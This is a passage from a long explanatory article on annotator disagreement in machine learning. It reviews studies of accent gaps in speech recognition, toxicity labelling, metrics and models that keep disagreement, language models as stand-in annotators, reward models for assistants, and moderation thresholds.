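H is the number of words the program got right, and S, D and I are the numbers of words it replaced, left out and inserted. If a program gets 80 words out of 100 right and replaces the other 20, the word error rate is 20% but word information lost is 1 − 80²/100² = 0.36, so readers can't compare these results directly with Markl's.

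On average, the programs lost 0.14 more for people whose first language was not English. They also transcribed people born in NATO countries other than the United States better than people born outside NATO, even after adjustment for factors such as when the speakers began speaking English, whether they had lived in an English-speaking country, and whether their first language was Germanic. Where the loss would otherwise be 0.25, the estimates imply that it would be about 0.19 with Amazon and 0.21 with the other two for a speaker born in one of those NATO countries.

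DiChristofano and colleagues connect this result to the political power of the United States, but it's hard to tell from these data whether that is the reason. Most NATO members are European, so membership may also be a proxy for how schools teach English, or for languages that resemble English in ways the "Germanic" category misses. All the variables together explained only a quarter to a third of the variation between speakers. Birth country is easy to record accurately, but it is a poor predictor of how a particular person sounds.

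DiChristofano and colleagues also tried something like changing the listener. Google offered 16 settings for different kinds of English, including Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian. The researchers ran every recording through all 16 and kept the best transcript for each speaker, which a real user couldn't do without already knowing the correct words. The gap between first-language speakers and others shrank only from 0.17 to 0.14, so choosing a better setting would not have solved the problem.

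Those services are now five years old, and developers have often suggested that more data would close such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested this by running 16 speech recognition models from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*.

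The gap shrank by a statistically significant amount over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of these the newest model was back at the historical average. With 16 models, a trend needs a correlation of about −0.5 or stronger to count as significant, so the test may have missed improvements in the other six sets. It should still have detected steady, large progress.

Newer models were sometimes much worse. On one set of sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 percentage points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper. The increase for American speakers was much smaller. A developer can therefore release a model that is far less accurate for one accent while keeping good results on mainstream American speech. The comparison doesn't show one product getting worse with each update, since Meta built MMS to cover more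 than 1,000 languages.

Metzger and colleagues partly blame the tests that developers choose. Only 12 of 61 evaluations in the published reports on these models used a dataset designed to include varied accents. A developer who tests only on American speech may not notice if a new model gets worse for Ugandans.

Some of the accent groups in this study are very small. One of the datasets has four speakers for each first language, so its "Vietnamese English" is the speech of four people. Another part had no American speaker for comparison, so one of the researchers recorded a sample, and the "Mainstream US English" figure there measures how well the models transcribed that one recording.

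## Do systems improve when disagreement is kept?

A test on majority labels can't show whether a toxicity model has learned anything about the outvoted annotators, just as a test on American speech can't show how well a recogniser works for Ugandans. Researchers who score models in other ways find that keeping disagreement helps a model predict how particular people will label a comment. It helps less with predicting how a whole group will split, and makes little reliable difference to predicting the majority label.

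### Scores for disagreement

Suppose annotators A and B call a comment harmless and C calls it toxic. Three models could all get the majority label right and still differ a lot in what they predict about the annotators:

| Prediction | Majority label | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Wrong about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of "toxic", nobody objects | Correct | 1.54 | 0.65 | 1 of 3 people |
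| One in three objects, namely C | Correct | 0.64 | 0 | 0 of 3 people |
| One in three objects, namely A | Correct | 0.64 | 0 | 2 of 3 people |

Cross-entropy and Manhattan distance both compare the predicted share of "toxic" answers with the observed share. Developers also use cross-entropy as a training loss. With two possible labels, Manhattan distance is 2|s − p|, where s is the observed share and p is the predicted share, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The last column counts wrong predictions of individual annotators' answers, and the average of this count over a dataset is the annotator error rate. The model in the bottom row predicts the share exactly but predicts that the wrong annotator will dissent, so it makes more mistakes about individuals than the model that predicts no dissent.

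Cross-entropy has no upper limit. If a model gives "toxic" a probability of 0 and even one annotator chose that label, the loss is infinite. Bazaid and Zubiaga therefore don't rely on cross-entropy for language models that answer with a count, since an answer such as "none of three" means a probability of 0.

Manhattan distance is easier to read, but it depends heavily on how many people label each item. Suppose 40% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic and a model predicts exactly 40%. Three annotators can only produce a share of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the model's average distance is 0.46 through chance alone. With 12 annotators it is 0.23. The score can even favor overconfidence. With a single annotator, predicting 0% gives a lower (better) average distance than correctly predicting 40%, at 0.80 compared with 0.96.

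The choice of score can change which system wins. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that in EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, the team that ranked first on majority labels ranked 14th to 16th when the organisers scored predictions of the proportion of annotators who chose each label. The organisers of another series, Learning with Disagreements, have gradually moved away from majority labels. The 2021 edition covered images and text. The next, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), covered only subjective language tasks and concentrated on predicted proportions. In 2025 the organisers also scored predictions of individual annotators' answers.

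### Toxicity classifiers, rescored

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that perfectly predicting how annotators will split doesn't increase the number of people who agree with the final decision. If 40% of readers find a comment toxic, leaving it up displeases those readers, and removing it displeases the other 60%. Gordon and colleagues propose estimating how many people would agree with each decision, after correcting for annotators who answer inconsistently.

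Their correction uses Jigsaw's 1.8 million comments, including 100,696 cases where someone labelled the same comment again. Among comments with only 55% to 60% agreement, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. If f is the chance that a label differs from the one the person would usually give, two labels from the same person differ with probability 2f(1 − f). Setting this equal to 0.291 gives f ≈ 0.176.

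Now suppose six out of ten annotators call such a comment toxic. If x is the share of people who would usually call it toxic, then:

x(1 − f) + (1 − x)f = 0.6

This gives x ≈ 0.65. Removing the inconsistency turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains.

Gordon and colleagues then rescored a classifier built on a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. They also scored a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label correctly.

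| | Against majority labels | Against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| **Real classifier** | | |
| ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |
| **Perfect predictor of the majority** | | |
| ROC AUC | 1 | 0.734 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.774 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.494 |

ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Precision is the share of "toxic" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of "toxic" labels that the classifier catches. The last figure shows that even a perfect predictor of the majority label misses half of the settled "toxic" judgements, because the people who made them were in the minority.

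The exact size of the drop is uncertain. Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 2,662 cases where someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, since repeated labels give a better idea of that person's usual answer. The correction brought ROC AUC only about 36% closer to the figure based on those usual answers. Some inconsistency therefore probably remains in the corrected labels, and the perfect predictor's true score may be above 0.734. Another estimate of f gave 0.806, which is still far below 1. By contrast, a perfect predictor of the majority reaches 99.7% accuracy on a task where people choose between senses of a word.

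The 0.734 also isn't a ceiling for every model. A perfect predictor of the majority label gives the same score to a comment that 40% of people find toxic and one that nobody does. A model that ranked the first above the second would get a higher ROC AUC, and it could learn this ranking from the proportion of people who found each comment toxic.

### Training on every annotator's answers

Davani and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one that has a separate head for each annotator, using the Gab posts described earlier. Both had to predict the majority label. F1 was 0.573 for the ordinary model and 0.595 for the one with separate heads. The gain came from fewer false alarms, since precision rose from 0.50 to 0.59 while recall fell from 0.69 to 0.60. A developer might have achieved part of this by raising the ordinary model's cutoff.

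Keeping each annotator's labels didn't help by itself. When Davani and colleagues trained a separate model for each annotator, F1 fell to 0.535 because some annotators had labelled too few posts. On the Reddit posts labelled for emotions, the model with a head for each annotator scored higher than the ordinary model for joy and sadness but lower for the other four emotions. After the researchers removed annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, it scored higher on four of the six, but the two models' score ranges still largely overlapped.

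The heads were more useful for estimating uncertainty. On the Gab posts, the split among them matched the annotators' disagreement better than the ordinary model's confidence did. But a simpler model that Davani and colleagues trained only to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, so a developer who only wants to find divisive posts may not need to model each annotator. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found, on three toxicity datasets, that ordinary models trained on single labels are less confident where annotators disagree, so their confidence already gives some indication of disagreement.

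The gains are larger when the task is to predict how a particular person will rate a new comment. "Jury Learning" tested this on 5,000 comments, with ratings from 0 to 4. An ordinary classifier was off by 0.90 on average. A jury model using only demographic and other group information was off by 0.81, and the full model, which also learned individual habits, was off by 0.61. About 70% of the improvement came from information about individuals.

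Among the racial groups tested, prediction error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 with the ordinary classifier to 0.65 with the jury model. For Asian annotators, it fell from 0.83 to 0.62. For 550 sets of ten annotators who had rated the same comment, the error in predicting each set's average rating fell from 0.41 to 0.27.

This is good evidence that people's toxicity ratings follow patterns a model can learn. It's less surprising that the jury model did better, since the ordinary classifier had to give everyone the same prediction. The individual information also helps only with people who have already rated other comments, so a platform can't use this result to judge how well the model would predict a new user's opinion.

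### Large gains over weak baselines

Belay and colleagues report much bigger improvements in predicting majority labels. They tested models of annotators or groups of annotators on about 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. Their main measure was macro-F1, which averages F1 over the possible labels. On hate speech, average macro-F1 was 0.612 for models trained on majority labels and 0.739 for models with a head for each annotator or group.

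Some of the baselines look broken. On the isiZulu hate speech data, macro-F1 rose from 0.210 for the baseline to 0.897. A program that gave every post the most common label would score about 0.23, so the baseline had apparently learned nothing. Clustering can't explain the rise either, because that dataset had only three annotators and each was their own "group". Without isiZulu, the average gain on hate speech falls from 13 percentage points to 8, and the median gain across all 13 hate speech datasets is about 6.

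The English hate speech data have the same problem. Belay and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.474 for the baseline and 0.736 for their best model, but a program that never answered "hate" would score about 0.475. Davani and colleagues used the same Gab posts, and the precision and recall of their ordinary model imply a macro-F1 of roughly 0.76, which is higher than Belay's best result. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different language models and test procedures, but it makes a 26-point gain from keeping disagreement hard to believe.

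Clustering annotators looks better when compared with modelling each one separately. In 13 of the 15 datasets where Belay and colleagues could form groups, their best grouped model beat their best model of individual annotators. This makes sense when a few people supply most of the labels. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, one annotator labelled 46% of the posts and another labelled 4%, too few for a good model of that person.

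### Where the gains vanish

Bazaid and Zubiaga's test is smaller but more informative, because they separated the comments that divided annotators from those that didn't. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, with three annotators for each dialect. The three agreed on 66% of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga then trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, in three ways. These are the averages over both models and the three dialects:

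| Trained on | Macro-F1 | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.751 | 0.508 |
| Proportions | 0.751 | 0.486 |
| Each annotator's labels | 0.755 | 0.470 |

Keeping disagreement made no statistically clear difference to macro-F1 in any of 16 comparisons. Manhattan distance changed clearly in five of the 16, and one of those changes was for the worse. Four of the five were on Egyptian comments.

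The averages also hide a trade-off. Training on proportions usually brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on comments that had divided them, but further away on unanimous ones. A model can produce this pattern by making every prediction less extreme, without learning which comments are contested. When Bazaid and Zubiaga tested directly whether models had learned this, the Arabic models ranked a contested comment above a unanimous one 58% to 67% of the time. A simple program based on word frequencies did so 59% to 60% of the time.

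The small number of votes per comment is a more plausible explanation for these weak results than careless labelling. Three votes are a poor guide to how a wider group would split. Three others might have agreed on a comment that divided the first three, and no model can predict that from the text. Careless labelling is unlikely because the annotators repeated their own answers on 93% of the 96 comments that the researchers showed them again, far more often than in Abercrombie's experiment.

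### Language models as stand-ins for annotators

When human ratings are expensive, a developer might ask a language model to predict the missing ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga tried this with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. They told it that three Arabic speakers had judged a comment and asked how many had called it sexist. Its Manhattan distance was between 0.36 and 0.49, and it did better on this measure than every trained Arabic model on three of the four test sets. But on most test sets it was no better than the word-frequency program at finding contested comments.

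Smaller models often couldn't do the task at all. When the test combined all three dialects, Jais-2 answered "3" for almost every comment. Fanar gave a number above 3 for 958 of the 1,347 comments, although there were only three annotators.

The researchers also showed models eight examples of a particular annotator's labels and asked them to imitate that person. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this reduced the annotator error rate on the Saudi and Egyptian comments but raised it from 20.6% to 23.7% on the Moroccan ones. Eight examples may be too few, and training probably helps. In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi describe the system that won the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, a language model trained to learn from such examples. They found that the examples were crucial to its performance.

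A model can be prompted to answer as a member of a group, such as "a 60-year-old conservative woman", without examples of anyone's labels. But Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Demographics* that even models trained on annotators' demographic details learned little about how those details relate to the annotators' answers. Most of the improvement from training came from learning the habits of individual annotators. Demographics predict individual ratings only weakly, so a prompt is unlikely to do much better.

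In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B, to match the spread of human answers. Each model gave a label, an explanation and a confidence score, and training rewarded scores close to the share of annotators who chose that label. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the predictions were from the observed share of "offensive" answers on 3,057 posts that five people had rated.

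| | Qwen-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 27 | 32 |
| Trained on majority labels | 20 | 24 |
| Trained to match the spread | 16 | 17 |

The models in the bottom row matched the majority label 83% to 84% of the time, less than a percentage point above the best alternative Lu and colleagues tried. So this method, too, mainly improved the predicted proportions.

Qwen also needed human ratings of the same kind of material. When Lu and colleagues trained it on sarcasm or sentiment and then tested it on offensiveness, its predictions were off by 23 or 24 points. This was only slightly better than with no extra training, so the model had learned little about disagreement in general. A developer can probably use a model to extend human ratings to similar comments, but not to replace them on a new task.

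Models also judge the same comments differently. On the Egyptian test set, Fanar labelled 2.26 times as many comments sexist as the annotators' majority did. On the Saudi set, Jais-2 labelled only 0.73 times as many as the majority did. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments on every test set, even though its prompt contained the annotators' definition of sexism.

Bazaid examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly called sexist and both trained models labelled correctly. Bazaid classed 35 of them as religious or modesty advice, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. All three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 not sexist. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83% to 85% of the time with the two annotators who called the most comments sexist, but only 73% of the time with the third. A developer who replaced all three annotators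 with the model would therefore favour two people's standards over the third's, probably without noticing.

### One reward score for many raters

The same problem arises when developers train assistants on human ratings. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give each reply a score, r, such that:

probability that a rater prefers reply 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

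The developer then trains the assistant to produce replies with high scores. If raters choose reply 1 over reply 2 60% of the time, the best-fitting difference between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The difference is the same whether every rater is undecided and chose reply 1 six times out of ten, or 60% of raters always prefer reply 1 and the other 40% always prefer reply 2. In the second case, training pushes the assistant towards a reply that the same 40% of people will dislike every time.

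*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early assistant. OpenAI hired about 40 people to write and compare replies. Those who supplied training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of people in their training data and 69.6% accurate for people outside it.

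The reward models therefore matched a rater about as often as another rater would have, which is a respectable result. The small drop for new raters suggests that the scores didn't just reflect the tastes of a few people. But when two people choose differently between the same two replies, a single score for each reply must be wrong about one of them. The figures also don't show how much of the 27% disagreement was stable preference.

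How developers ask the question also matters. Xu and Jurgens cite research showing that rating replies on a scale and choosing between two replies capture related but distinct judgements. Someone may rate two replies equally good and still pick one when forced to choose, and the reward model will be trained on that choice as if it were a real preference.

Developers could instead train a model to predict a separate score for each rater or group, much as Davani and colleagues gave each annotator a separate output head. They would then have to decide whose score applies to a new user. For matters of taste, such as whether a reply should be brief, the assistant can ask the user. Asking works less well when the user requests a joke about a religion, because the people who might object aren't in the conversation.

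### Ratings, privacy and decisions

The most obvious drawback of keeping disagreement is that it requires more ratings per comment. With a budget of 15,000 ratings, a developer can collect three ratings for each of 5,000 comments or 12 for each of 1,250. The second option halves the chance error in the proportions, as in the 40% example above, but gives the model a quarter as many comments to learn from. A sensible compromise is to collect many ratings per comment for the test set, where chance error distorts every comparison, and fewer for the training set.

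Keeping disagreement may also reduce annotators' privacy. A model with a head for each annotator predicts how that person would label comments about sexism, race or religion, including comments they never saw. Removing names may not be enough to protect annotators. Each of Bazaid and Zubiaga's dialect groups has only one woman, so anyone who matched genders to the annotator numbers could find her answer to every comment in her dialect. The researchers release the data only on request.

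Finally, a platform that has predicted the proportions still needs a rule for acting on them. Let q be the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. Suppose that leaving it up does harm a to each of those readers, and that removing it does harm b to each of the others. Removal does less harm when qa > (1 − q)b, which means when:

q > b / (a + b)

If a forum's owners think that leaving up a toxic comment is twice as bad for a reader as losing a harmless one, they should remove any comment that more than a third of readers would find toxic. They would then remove a comment that 40% of readers would find toxic, even though its majority label is "not toxic". But the owners have to decide how bad each mistake is, and people who disagree about toxicity will probably disagree about that too.

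Sending divisive comments to human moderators avoids a fixed cutoff, but it works only if the model can find those comments. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's test on all three dialects, the version of MARBERT trained on proportions predicted a split on 49% of the comments. From the scores they report, it would have caught about 63% of the comments that divided the annotators, compared with 49% if the same number had been picked at random. A platform using it would have to pay people to review nearly half of its comments and would still miss more than a third of the divisive ones.
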